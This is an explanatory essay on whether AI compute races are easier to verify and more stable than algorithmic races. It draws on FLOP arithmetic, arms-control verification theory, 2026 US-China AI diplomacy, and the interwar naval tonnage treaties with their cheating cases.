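# Are AI races in computing power easier to verify and more stable than races in algorithms?

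## Two kinds of AI race and the claim about them

An AI race is a competition between companies, or between states, to build more capable AI than their rivals. A competitor can pull ahead by acquiring more computer chips and running them for longer, or by finding better methods, which let the same chips produce a better model. People who think about AI treaties often argue that a race in chips is easier to watch, check and limit by agreement than a race in methods, and some add that it is more stable. This is plausible because chips sit in very large buildings and use a lot of electricity, whereas a new method may amount to a few lines of code that a dozen people know about. But the claim combines several others about counting, secrecy and how rivals behave, and some of these could be true while the rest are false.

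### Chips, training runs and FLOP

A present-day AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters. A developer sets them in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process a huge body of text or other data, divided into fragments called tokens. After each batch, the chips adjust the parameters so that the model predicts the data a little better. Large runs last weeks or months. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Developers also use chips for experiments, mostly smaller runs that test whether a change of method helps. The computing power used for training, inference and experiments is called "compute".

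The unit of training compute is the FLOP: one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. For a dense model, meaning one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a simple approximation gives the total:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the sum of two steps in training. The forward pass, which runs a token through the model, takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which uses the error to work out how each parameter should change, takes about 4 more. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

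Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP. Analysts convert stocks of different chips into "H100-equivalents", based on Nvidia's H100. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at best in the number formats usual for training, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real run. At that rate, the run would take about 17 days on 10,000 H100s and nearly six months on 1,000.

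This arithmetic explains much of the appeal of regulating compute. Anyone who knows how many chips a developer has, and how long and how hard they ran, can calculate an upper limit on the size of the training run without seeing the model. A chip count alone is not enough, because a small stock can reach the same total by running longer. This is why some proposals call for compute accounting, which means keeping and checking records of how many chips exist, where they are, and how much computation they have done for what purpose. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests a modest version, in which companies could tell the public or trusted partners, before a frontier run begins, when they expect it to start and end and how many FLOP they expect it to take.

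The formula is less exact than it looks. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those belong in the formula. Training also now includes long periods in which the model generates attempts at a task and learns from how they score, and generating those attempts is inference. An inspector therefore can't assume that training and inference look different on the chips.

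### What better methods add

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If last year's method needed 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some score and this year's needs 2.5 × 10²⁴, efficiency has risen fourfold. The gain may come from a better model design, cleaner data, a better training procedure, or several of these. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date.

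An accurate count of FLOP can give the wrong answer about which developer is ahead. Suppose developer A trains with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses the methods of the reference date, while developer B has only 10²⁵ FLOP but uses secret methods that are five times as efficient. An inspector who counts FLOP would report that A leads by four to one. In effective compute, however, A has 4 × 10²⁵ and B has 5 × 10²⁵, so B is 25% ahead. Using a single multiplier is a simplification, because a method can help more in large runs than in small ones, or help with programming and hardly at all with anything else.

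The two races are best understood as ideal types. In a compute-counting race, the lead depends mainly on how many chips a side has and how large its training runs are. In an algorithmic race, it depends mainly on better methods, which a side can keep secret. Theorists of arms races have long drawn a similar distinction between quantity and quality. Any actual competition mixes the two, because developers need chips to run the experiments that produce new methods, and they need good methods to make the chips useful. As AI systems do more of the research themselves, the two become harder to separate, because a company can then use compute for inference to develop new methods.

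### Verifiable and stable are different properties

Monitoring means collecting information about what another party does. Verification means using that information to judge whether the party is keeping an agreement. Taking a satellite photograph of a new data centre is monitoring. Verification would be using the photograph, electricity bills and chip records to conclude that the centre can't have exceeded an agreed limit. States routinely monitor each other's weapons without a treaty, but verification requires an agreement.

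Stability also has two senses. A race has arms race stability when neither side gains by speeding up its build-up, and crisis stability when neither side gains by striking first. A race can have the first without the second. For example, two states might expand their data centres steadily for years, each convinced that a sprint would only make the other sprint too, yet one might see an advantage in sabotaging the other's largest site just before an important training run finished. Good verification may help with either kind of stability, but it is distinct from both, and a race that everyone can measure can still get more dangerous every year.

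### The claim in five premises

Spelled out, the argument for the compute-counting race needs at least the following.

1. Outsiders can observe and count chips and establish what the chips are doing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, includes the use of compute for training or inference and the location of the hardware among the things that verification could cover. It describes four ways of checking: audits by people, software that leaves audit trails, mechanisms in the hardware itself, and protection for whistleblowers. The premise fails if a state can hide enough chips for a significant run, or if a developer can pass off a forbidden run on declared chips as ordinary inference.

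2. The count tracks capability. Without this a treaty could be perfectly verifiable and useless. Evidence that rivals' methods often differ enough to reverse the order, as with developers A and B, would count heavily against it. So would evidence that methods improve so fast that a ceiling on compute soon stops constraining what anyone can build.

3. Nobody can observe or limit progress in methods in the same way. This is easy to take for granted, and probably shouldn't be. Experiments use chips, researchers change employers, and anyone with access to a released model can test it. If such traces let outsiders follow the state of a rival's methods fairly well, or if a cap on experimental compute slowed the search for new ones, the contrast between the two races would shrink even though everything said about chips remained true.

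4. Checking does not cost too much secrecy. An inspector who confirms the size of a run may also learn how the developer carried it out, or where a data centre is easiest to attack. If the only reliable checks exposed code, data or parameters, the premise would be false for practical purposes, because a developer whose lead lay in its methods would be handing over the lead.

5. A race that outsiders can verify is also more stable. The evidence against this would be races in which both sides saw each other's numbers clearly and the sight made them build faster, or gave one of them a reason to strike. The American political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1958 that races in quality are the safer kind, and if that carries over to AI the premise is backwards.

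The premises about chips, secrecy and methods together support a conclusion about verifiability. The claim about stability rests entirely on the last premise. The premise about capability determines whether a verified limit would be worth having.

The claim is also comparative. DigiconAsia's *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?* (2026) reported the view of Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, that verifying a slowdown in AI would be harder than traditional arms control. Even if they are right, the claim could still be true, because it only requires compute to be easier to verify than algorithms, which is much less demanding than being as easy to verify as missiles. But governments deciding whether to sign an agreement need compute to be as easy to verify as missiles, or nearly so. A limit on compute may be easier to check than a limit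 on algorithms and still be too hard to check for either side to rely on.

### The setting in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", reprinted in full in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that the companies may be close to automating AI research, that development could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but do not ask anyone to slow down now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. According to experts cited in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026),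 the statement appeals to government because no company can credibly slow down by itself, so the companies want a neutral party to verify that a slowdown is happening. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by pressing on although all would prefer a joint halt.

The statement doesn't specify what the tools would measure. It mentions neither chips nor FLOP, and the danger it describes, automated research, lies at least half in the algorithmic race. The signatories also disagree about what they want. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form such tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than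 good, but signed because a planned approach is better than a panicked one.

Diplomacy between the United States and China has also advanced, though on other matters. In September, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI within their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the summit in Washington later that month, they agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a further round in November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026, gives the Chinese account). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November,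 Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, while Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Afterwards, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

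None of this is a limit on compute. As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have publicly proposed a joint ceiling on chips or training runs. An outside proposal came close in September, when the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), but that was advice to the negotiators. Domestic law already uses counts of compute. The European Union's 2024 AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but a developer that meets those duties may train as large a model as it likes.

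The existing limits on chips between the two rivals are imposed by the United States on China. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access further, including to data centres abroad where Chinese entities rent computing power. Such export controls involve no agreed numerical limit and give China no right to check anything on the American side. The rented data centres also complicate the premise that outsiders can count a state's chips, because some of the computing power it uses may be abroad.

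## What makes an armament easy or hard to verify

An arms race costs both sides money they could save by agreeing beforehand on the balance of power it would leave. Such agreements are rare, and in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to the inspections that most agreements would need.

### Enough access to reassure, too much to be safe

Their model has two states. One can arm in secret. The other wants to prevent this, and can respond by attacking or by building up its own forces. In a deal, the first state stays unarmed and the second makes concessions in return. But the first state could pocket the concessions and arm anyway, so the second must monitor it and have a good enough chance of catching it. How good depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first state keeps its word if

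[s + (1 − s) × d] × R ≥ s × G − k

Here s is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the monitor catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. R is what the two states together save by having the deal, which is the most the monitor can offer as a reward. G is what the first state would gain by becoming armed, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the monitor catches the effort or because the effort succeeds and the new weapons soon become known. The right side is the expected profit from cheating.

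Suppose, using invented numbers, that lasting peace is worth 100 to the two states together, and that without a deal the monitor would end up with 70 and the other state with 20. The deal then saves 10. Once armed, the other state could get 80, a gain of 60. If a secret effort costs 1 and succeeds one time in ten, the expected profit from cheating is 0.1 × 60 − 1, or 5, and the monitor needs at least a 44% chance of detection in each period to deter it. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If satellites and spies alone can meet it, the two states don't need inspectors. The faster a state could build the weapon, and the more the weapon would matter, the better the monitoring has to be.

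If satellites and spies are not enough, the arming state has to let inspectors in, and an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Suppose the two states are dividing something worth 100, and this knowledge raises what the monitor could get by attacking, or by building up, from 70 to 76. The other state could expel the inspectors and start arming, which is worth about 25 to it. Together these exceed 100, so no bargain can keep both states in. A deal therefore also requires that access not reveal so much that the monitor would rather exploit it than keep the agreement. When the least access that reassures one side exceeds the most that is safe for the other, no level of access works. Without this transparency-security trade-off, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the arming state could let inspectors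 go everywhere.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections even though it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the weapons ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as evidence of weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could watch under construction, but not armies or air forces. Limits on those would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks were. In the Cold War, a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, while the 1972 SALT I agreement succeeded because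 satellites could by then check compliance.

The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the cases were important, but that share doesn't show how many other failures the trade-off explains. The trade-off also depends partly on how dangerous leaders think inspections are. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders dropped their long-standing objection to inspections after concluding that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, though the factories and missiles had not changed much.

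### Telling uses apart, and what else an inspector sees

In 2023, Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, argued that two features of a technology determine how severe the trade-off is. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when distinguishability is low, and they learn more than the inspection requires when integration is high.

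Vaynman and Volpe applied this scheme to 24 weapons technologies, which gave them 29 cases because some technologies changed type over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970. There are few obstacles to agreement. (2 cases) | Warships. States can agree, but they rely on their own intelligence or restrict what inspectors see. (16 cases) |
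| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material. Inspectors need close access, but it exposes little else. (6 cases) | Anti-satellite weapons since about 1970. This is the "dead zone", where agreements fail. (5 cases) |

The other technologies in the dead zone are cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles and modern biotechnology. The only agreement covering any of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, has never had a proper verification system. Anti-satellite weapons show how the two features combine. American and Soviet negotiators tried to ban them in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so the Soviet side wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Inspections could in principle have shown what a spacecraft was for, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984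 that inspections might reveal too much about other American systems.

Vaynman and Coe credit the success of SALT I to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe point out that the missiles themselves had changed. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched missiles and space rockets from similar pads with the same boosters, but by the end of the decade it was putting its missiles in underground silos. Both changes probably helped. The second explanation implies that AI verification could become easier or harder even if the sensors stay the same. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024), which applies the scheme to AI, cites researchers who expect chips built for inference to be distinguishable from chips built for training. But training now includes inference, which makes such a distinction less likely.

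Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities. But they are thinking of military AI systems whose purpose is hidden in their code, and they excluded components such as microprocessors from their 24 technologies. None of their cases closely resembles a data centre full of chips, so placing one in their scheme requires a separate argument.

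### A training cluster and a training method

A large training cluster is easy to see, but an outsider can learn very little from its size and power use about what the chips are working on. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Hickey rates the distinguishability of compute as only low to medium. Integration is about as high as it could be, since much of the economy uses such chips. A treaty that limited only training for military use would therefore put the cluster in the dead zone, even though the building is easy to see.

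But a treaty can be made easier to verify by broadening what it limits. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that states worried about swarms of intelligent drones could ban all small armed drones, because nobody can tell from the outside which ones have the intelligent software. Similarly, a treaty could limit every AI training run above a certain size, whoever carries it out and for whatever purpose. Inspectors would then only need to establish a run's size. Such a limit would give up civilian benefits, though it would be less drastic than an example from Coe and Vaynman, who remark that the great powers could have made limits on mechanised armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, if they had been willing to live without them.

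With a limit of that kind, the cluster is like a warship in that outsiders can recognise it, but inspectors can't examine it closely without learning a lot of other things. The cluster is a worse case because there is less time to detect a violation. A battleship took years to build, which gave spies years to notice, while a forbidden run on chips that a state already has might take weeks or months. In the model above, s is high, so the monitor needs a better chance of detection in each period. Daley writes that a regime that discovers a run after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

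Private ownership may make verification a little easier. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer where private firms with no security role run the sites and a free press already reports on them. That describes some American data centres better than Chinese ones, and it becomes less true as AI companies take on military work. Companies also have secrets to protect, and chemical firms pressed for restrictions on inspectors for this reason when governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

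An unpublished training method is much harder to verify than a cluster. Hickey rates the distinguishability of algorithms as very low, since developers share the broad principles but guard the details closely. The same method can train a model to teach algebra or to plan an air campaign without modification. Inspection results could also soon be out of date, because a developer can change the code after the inspectors leave, as Lamberth and Scharre observe of military software in general. An inspector who reads the code well enough to identify the method has also learned it, so verification would reveal nearly everything the developer wants to keep secret. Inspecting a cluster may avoid this problem, because the inspector wants to know the number of FLOP, and an engineer might find a way to reveal that without revealing how the run works.

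Vaynman and Volpe care about integration because it determines what else an inspector learns. Inspecting a method that improves every model a company makes would expose a good deal of the company's business, even if only a dozen people knew the method. Such a method belongs in the dead zone, probably deeper in than anything on their list. Coe and Vaynman draw a similar contrast within nuclear weapons. Plants that produce nuclear material are few, large and slow, whereas turning the material into a bomb is a small job that a state can do quickly and disguise as ordinary explosives testing.

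### Whether better monitoring can shrink the room for agreement

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) argues that better sensors and analysis need not solve the problem of verification, because technology that improves monitoring also gives a rival more information that it can use to do harm. Daley goes further, arguing that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a set size in advance, and each side hands over records of chip use. A rival with good AI could infer from these records how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are, and how fast the country could mobilise computing power in a crisis. So each side restricts what it provides. The restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement at home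 use to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks need more access, which increases the fear of spying and leads to further restrictions.

Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. The inspection channel should separate the information needed to judge compliance with the treaty from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they don't need. The inspected side should also be able to check what the other side collected, kept and disclosed. Cryptographic methods might do part of this, but Daley calls it conjecture whether any system could do it against a determined state.

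He also separates three ways round a compute limit that people tend to lump together. The first is to hide a cluster, which is a detection problem that more satellites or tips from insiders would help with. The second is to split a run between companies or countries, which is an accounting problem. Inspectors might see every piece without knowing that the pieces belong together or whose total they should count towards. The third is to improve algorithmic efficiency, which lets a developer stay within the limit, with perfect records, and still build what the limit was supposed to prevent. No amount of access to the chips would fix that. The remedy is to change the limit, which does not depend on filterability.

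Instruments can't settle how much doubt is acceptable, either. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, notes that states generally make the judgment involved in verification "at the political level". Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, similarly found that states agree on verification when the main players at home and abroad want an accord and think that workable checks won't be too burdensome. Players who don't want limits add to the difficulties in order to prevent an agreement. Daley gives an example from the history of test bans. A state could muffle an underground test by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed the most favourable conditions for this kind of cheating, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to carry out. Early in 1963, Moscow was offering three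 inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven, and neither number came from the science. The Reagan administration later said that a complete test ban was not a priority even if it could be verified, so doubts about verification can't have been the only obstacle.

If adequacy is a political judgment, then Daley's loop depends on politics too, and it need not occur. Coe and Vaynman's model also suggests that it need not. Better analysis lowers the amount of access the monitor needs, because the monitor can learn more from each record, but it also lowers the amount the other side can safely grant. The room for agreement shrinks only if the safe amount falls faster than the needed amount, and Daley gives no evidence that it does. A rival will also work out whatever it can from satellite pictures and electricity use with or without a treaty, so the treaty is responsible only for what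 its own records add.

The loop has also run backwards at least once. In the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections anywhere and at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept such inspections at home. In the second round of talks they asked only for intrusive inspection of a single production site, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile as it left without revealing the details of permitted ones. They knew this would miss some violations, but both sides accepted that and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

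The loop is still a serious danger for AI, for two reasons that mattered less with missiles. A state that hands over records today can't know what a rival's AI will be able to extract from them in five years, so it has to assume the worst. Efficiency gains would also force the parties to keep lowering the limit. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute needed for a given score in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a limit would have to fall sixteenfold in three years to cap the same level of performance. A lower limit covers smaller and more ordinary data centres, so each revision would reopen the question of access and let opponents of the treaty argue again that the checks were inadequate.

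## Naval tonnage limits between the world wars

From 1923 to the end of 1936, the world's largest navies limited their battleships by weight under a treaty with no right of inspection. The treaty is probably the closest precedent for a limit on compute. Battleships were hard to hide, but much of what decided a sea battle was smaller and easier to keep secret.

### What the Washington Treaty counted

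After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all had ambitious shipbuilding plans and little appetite for paying for them. Britain had won the Dreadnought race before 1914 by outbuilding Germany, but by 1921 it was nearly bankrupt, as Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) recounts. That November the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the powers stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), scrap many of those they had, and fix the ratio between their fleets. Five powers signed a treaty on 6 February 1922. The text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these totals:

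| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| **British Empire** | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| **Japan** | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| **France** | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| **Italy** | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The capital-ship totals were ceilings for the fleets that would eventually replace the existing ones. Until then, each navy could keep the ships that the treaty listed by name.

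A limit on total tonnage alone would have let a navy put its whole allowance into a few huge ships, so the powers also limited the size of each ship. A capital ship could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches. Carriers could not exceed 27,000 tons, though each power could build two of up to 33,000. Any other warship could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, with no limit on how many a navy could have. The powers also agreed to a ten-year building holiday during which, with a few exceptions, nobody would start a new capital ship. After that, a navy could replace a capital ship once it was 20 years old.

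The tonnage limits required a counting rule, an agreed convention for what counts as one unit and for how much. A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight, so it changes whenever the crew takes on fuel or shells. The obvious rule was to weigh every ship with the same fraction of its fuel and stores aboard. The American negotiators objected that their ships had to cross the Pacific and needed much more fuel than, say, an Italian ship built for the Mediterranean, which could use that weight for guns and armour. The compromise was "standard displacement", the weight of the ship complete, crewed, armed and stocked for war, but without fuel or reserve boiler water. No ship ever sailed in that condition, and the definition applied only to ships completed later. Existing ships kept whatever figure their own navy had given them.

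### Checking without inspectors

Each power had to tell the others which ships it was replacing, when its government had authorised the new ones, and when the builders laid each keel. It also had to report each new ship's standard displacement, length, width and draught (how deep it sat in the water). The other powers could not board ships or enter dockyards to check.

Governments relied on their own intelligence instead. Munson's *ONI and the Washington Naval Conference of 1921-1922* describes how the US Office of Naval Intelligence did this with a staff of 42, down from more than 300 during the war. Its attachés, naval officers posted to embassies, read Tokyo's newspapers and the Japanese navy's professional journals, and visited dockyards when they could. They also talked to travellers and to Japanese acquaintances, some of whom were drunk. About 95% of what the office wanted to know came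 from Japanese-language publications. After the conference, its analysts assumed that every signatory would cheat and saw their job as finding out how.

These methods worked well for counting ships. Before the conference, the office admitted that it could not tell how many vessels Japan was building, but the count became straightforward under the treaty. It also helped that ships took a long time to build. According to Naval Gazing, no country ever started building a proper battleship after entering a war and finished it in time to fight.

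Even when the American analysts knew about a Japanese ship, they often could not establish its tonnage. The German battleship Bismarck, completed in 1940, shows why. An observer can estimate length and beam from a photograph, but not draught. According to the naval history site NavWeaps, Bismarck drew 28.5 feet at its standard displacement of 41,673 tons and 30.5 feet at 45,202 tons, so each foot of draught corresponded to about 1,800 tons. Germany declared 35,000 tons, an understatement of about 6,700 tons, or about four feet of draught. Loading the ship fully added another 7,500 tons, more than the understatement, so anyone who noticed Bismarck riding low could attribute it to fuel. The definition of standard displacement had made national figures comparable, but it had also made them hard to check by eye. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30% by reporting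 a false draught, and that larger excesses became increasingly obvious.

Munson also writes that American intelligence concentrated on ship numbers and tonnage because it could get those figures, and neglected how well Japanese equipment worked and how the Japanese navy meant to fight. Its own experts warned at the time that no simple formula could measure naval power.

### Where the competition went

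The conference left the number of smaller warships unlimited because Britain wanted 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept. Delegates could agree only on a maximum size, taken from an existing British class. Navies then treated the maximum as the standard design and built "treaty cruisers" of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Japan moved fastest. Hoffman, a US Marine officer who taught history at the Naval Academy, estimated in 1991 that by 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, against 155,000 for the United States. Negotiators met at Geneva that year to limit the number of smaller warships, but failed because the British wanted many small cruisers and the Americans wanted fewer, larger ones.

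The Depression made governments keener to save money, and in London in 1930 they reached an agreement. The treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936 and set total tonnage limits for the three largest navies' cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The United States could have 18 cruisers with 8-inch guns, Britain 15 and Japan 12. For most of the newly limited ships, each navy had to report the ship's particulars within a month of laying the keel and again within a month of completion. France and Italy did not accept the new tonnage limits, which is partly why the treaty contained an escalator clause. A party that felt threatened by an outsider's shipbuilding could exceed its own limits after giving its reasons, and the others could then increase theirs in proportion.

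Extending the count to more kinds of ship did not restrict improvements within each ship, such as better armour. The first French treaty cruisers had almost no armour, whereas the later Suffren, designed to the same 10,000-ton limit, had a 50-millimetre belt over its machinery, according to Weapons and Warfare. The treaties restricted the rebuilding of old battleships more tightly. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines but generally could not change the main guns or their mountings. The powers then disagreed over whether raising the guns' elevation to increase their range counted as a change.

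The most important improvement that counting tonnage did not capture was in torpedoes. In the 1930s Japan secretly developed one that burned its fuel in pure oxygen instead of air, which is the nearest naval equivalent to a secret AI training method. It could run about 20 kilometres at nearly 50 knots, several times as far as American destroyers' torpedoes at a similar speed. The treaties limited the calibre of a cruiser's guns but not the range of its torpedoes. A cruiser that carried the new weapon weighed about the same as one that did not, and an attaché counting hulls would not have seen a difference.

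Aircraft improved just as fast, and the limits had the unplanned effect of pushing navies towards carriers, the weapon that went on to win the Pacific war. The treaty allowed navies to turn unfinished capital ships into carriers, and the United States converted two battlecruisers, Lexington and Saratoga. Hoffman argues that without the building holiday all three large navies would have spent more on battleships and less on carriers. The American admirals asked for carriers in the 1920s but ranked them last, after battleship modernisation, and once they expected the limits to end they asked for far more battleships than carriers. A cap on compute could similarly push developers towards better methods sooner than they would have moved on their own.

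### Overweight ships

Several navies cheated on weight. Typical cases looked like this:

| Ship | Declared (tons) | Actual standard displacement (tons) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mogami**, Japanese cruiser | 8,500 | about 11,000 | about 30% |
| **Gorizia**, Italian cruiser | 10,000 | 11,683 | 17% |
| **Bismarck**, German battleship | 35,000 | 41,673 | 19% |

The figure for Gorizia comes from Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia*. Hoffman puts the largest Japanese understatements at 3,000 tons. Germany had not signed the Washington Treaty, but in a 1935 agreement with Britain it had accepted the limits on individual ships in return for permission to build up to 35% of British strength. The United States stretched the rules as well. Lexington and Saratoga weighed 36,000 tons each, but the American navy kept listing them at 33,000, arguing that the 3,000-ton allowance for extra protection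 on old ships covered them too.

Hoffman says the Japanese understatements did not increase the number of ships the treaty allowed. That is true of the treaty cruisers of the 1920s, which had no limit on total tonnage, but less clearly true of Mogami and its three sisters. They carried 6.1-inch guns, and after 1930 Japan was limited to 100,450 tons of cruisers of that kind. Declaring each of the four ships at 2,500 tons below its real weight left enough declared tonnage for a fifth. Japan also designed the ships so that 8-inch gun turrets could replace the originals, and made the exchange after the treaties had lapsed, so an inspection at completion would have found the permitted guns.

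Rivals knew about some of the excess tonnage. In 1936 an aviation fuel explosion sent Gorizia into dock at Gibraltar, where the British examined it at leisure and concluded that it was well over the limit. In an exchange at the Nuremberg trials, reproduced on the Battleship Bismarck Website, the German naval commander Erich Raeder agreed that any foreign expert would see at once that two ships nominally of 10,000 tons had become ships of 26,000. Raeder was a defendant answering his own lawyer and had every reason to deny deceiving anyone, but a ship two and a half times its declared size would have been hard to miss. Bismarck's smaller excess escaped notice for longer. The Daily Express (1941) sensationally reported that a British officer who had watched the ship sink thought it far bigger than 35,000 tons. An American recognition card, the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Tirpitz* (1942),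 listed Bismarck's sister ship at 41,500 tons, which was about right but came too late to help enforce a treaty.

The extra weight seems to have had little military effect. Hoffman finds no sign that it decided any battle between Japan and the United States. Japan won its early night actions around Guadalcanal through better tactics, training and weapons, especially the torpedo, and aircraft decided most of the later fighting. Bismarck did sink the British battlecruiser Hood and then took very heavy damage before going down. Some of its 6,700 undeclared tons presumably helped, but it was one ship in a small fleet. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) sensibly argues that limits restrained even countries that cheated, since it is better to face a "10,000-ton" cruiser of 12,000 tons than one of 20,000 tons with 10-inch guns.

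### Japan's objection and withdrawal

Japan objected to the ratio because its planners had calculated that they needed 70% of American strength to win a battle in the western Pacific. They assumed that a fleet crossing an ocean to attack needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. If Japan had 70% of American strength, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, which was too little to attack successfully. At 60%, it would be 1.67 times as strong, which was enough. Japan accepted 60% at Washington in exchange for a freeze on new fortifications on most Pacific islands, which would leave an advancing American fleet without strong bases.

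By most measures this was a generous bargain for Japan. Its economy was 18% the size of America's, and the navy minister who negotiated the treaty, Katō Tomosaburō, told colleagues that it suited Japan to keep the richer powers tied to a ratio. Other officers found the treaty humiliating. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) relates that on the day Japan accepted, one of them, Katō Kanji, shouted in tears that the war with America had begun. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace how opposition then grew, particularly on the Naval General Staff, during a decade that looked tranquil from outside.

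The 1930 London treaty gave Japan 69.75% of the American total in the newly limited categories but only 60% in heavy cruisers, the ships its admirals cared about most. The United States agreed to finish its last heavy cruisers slowly, so that Japan would stay above 70% in that category until after the next conference. The compromise failed politically. Weeks after Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi forced the treaty through, an assassin shot him, and he eventually died. Katō Kanji's faction drove supporters of the treaty out of influential posts in the navy. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute in 2010, years of bargaining had turned naval ratios into measures of status as well as safety. If so, precise counting did some harm by attaching an exact number to the grievance, and ratios of AI compute could cause similar disputes.

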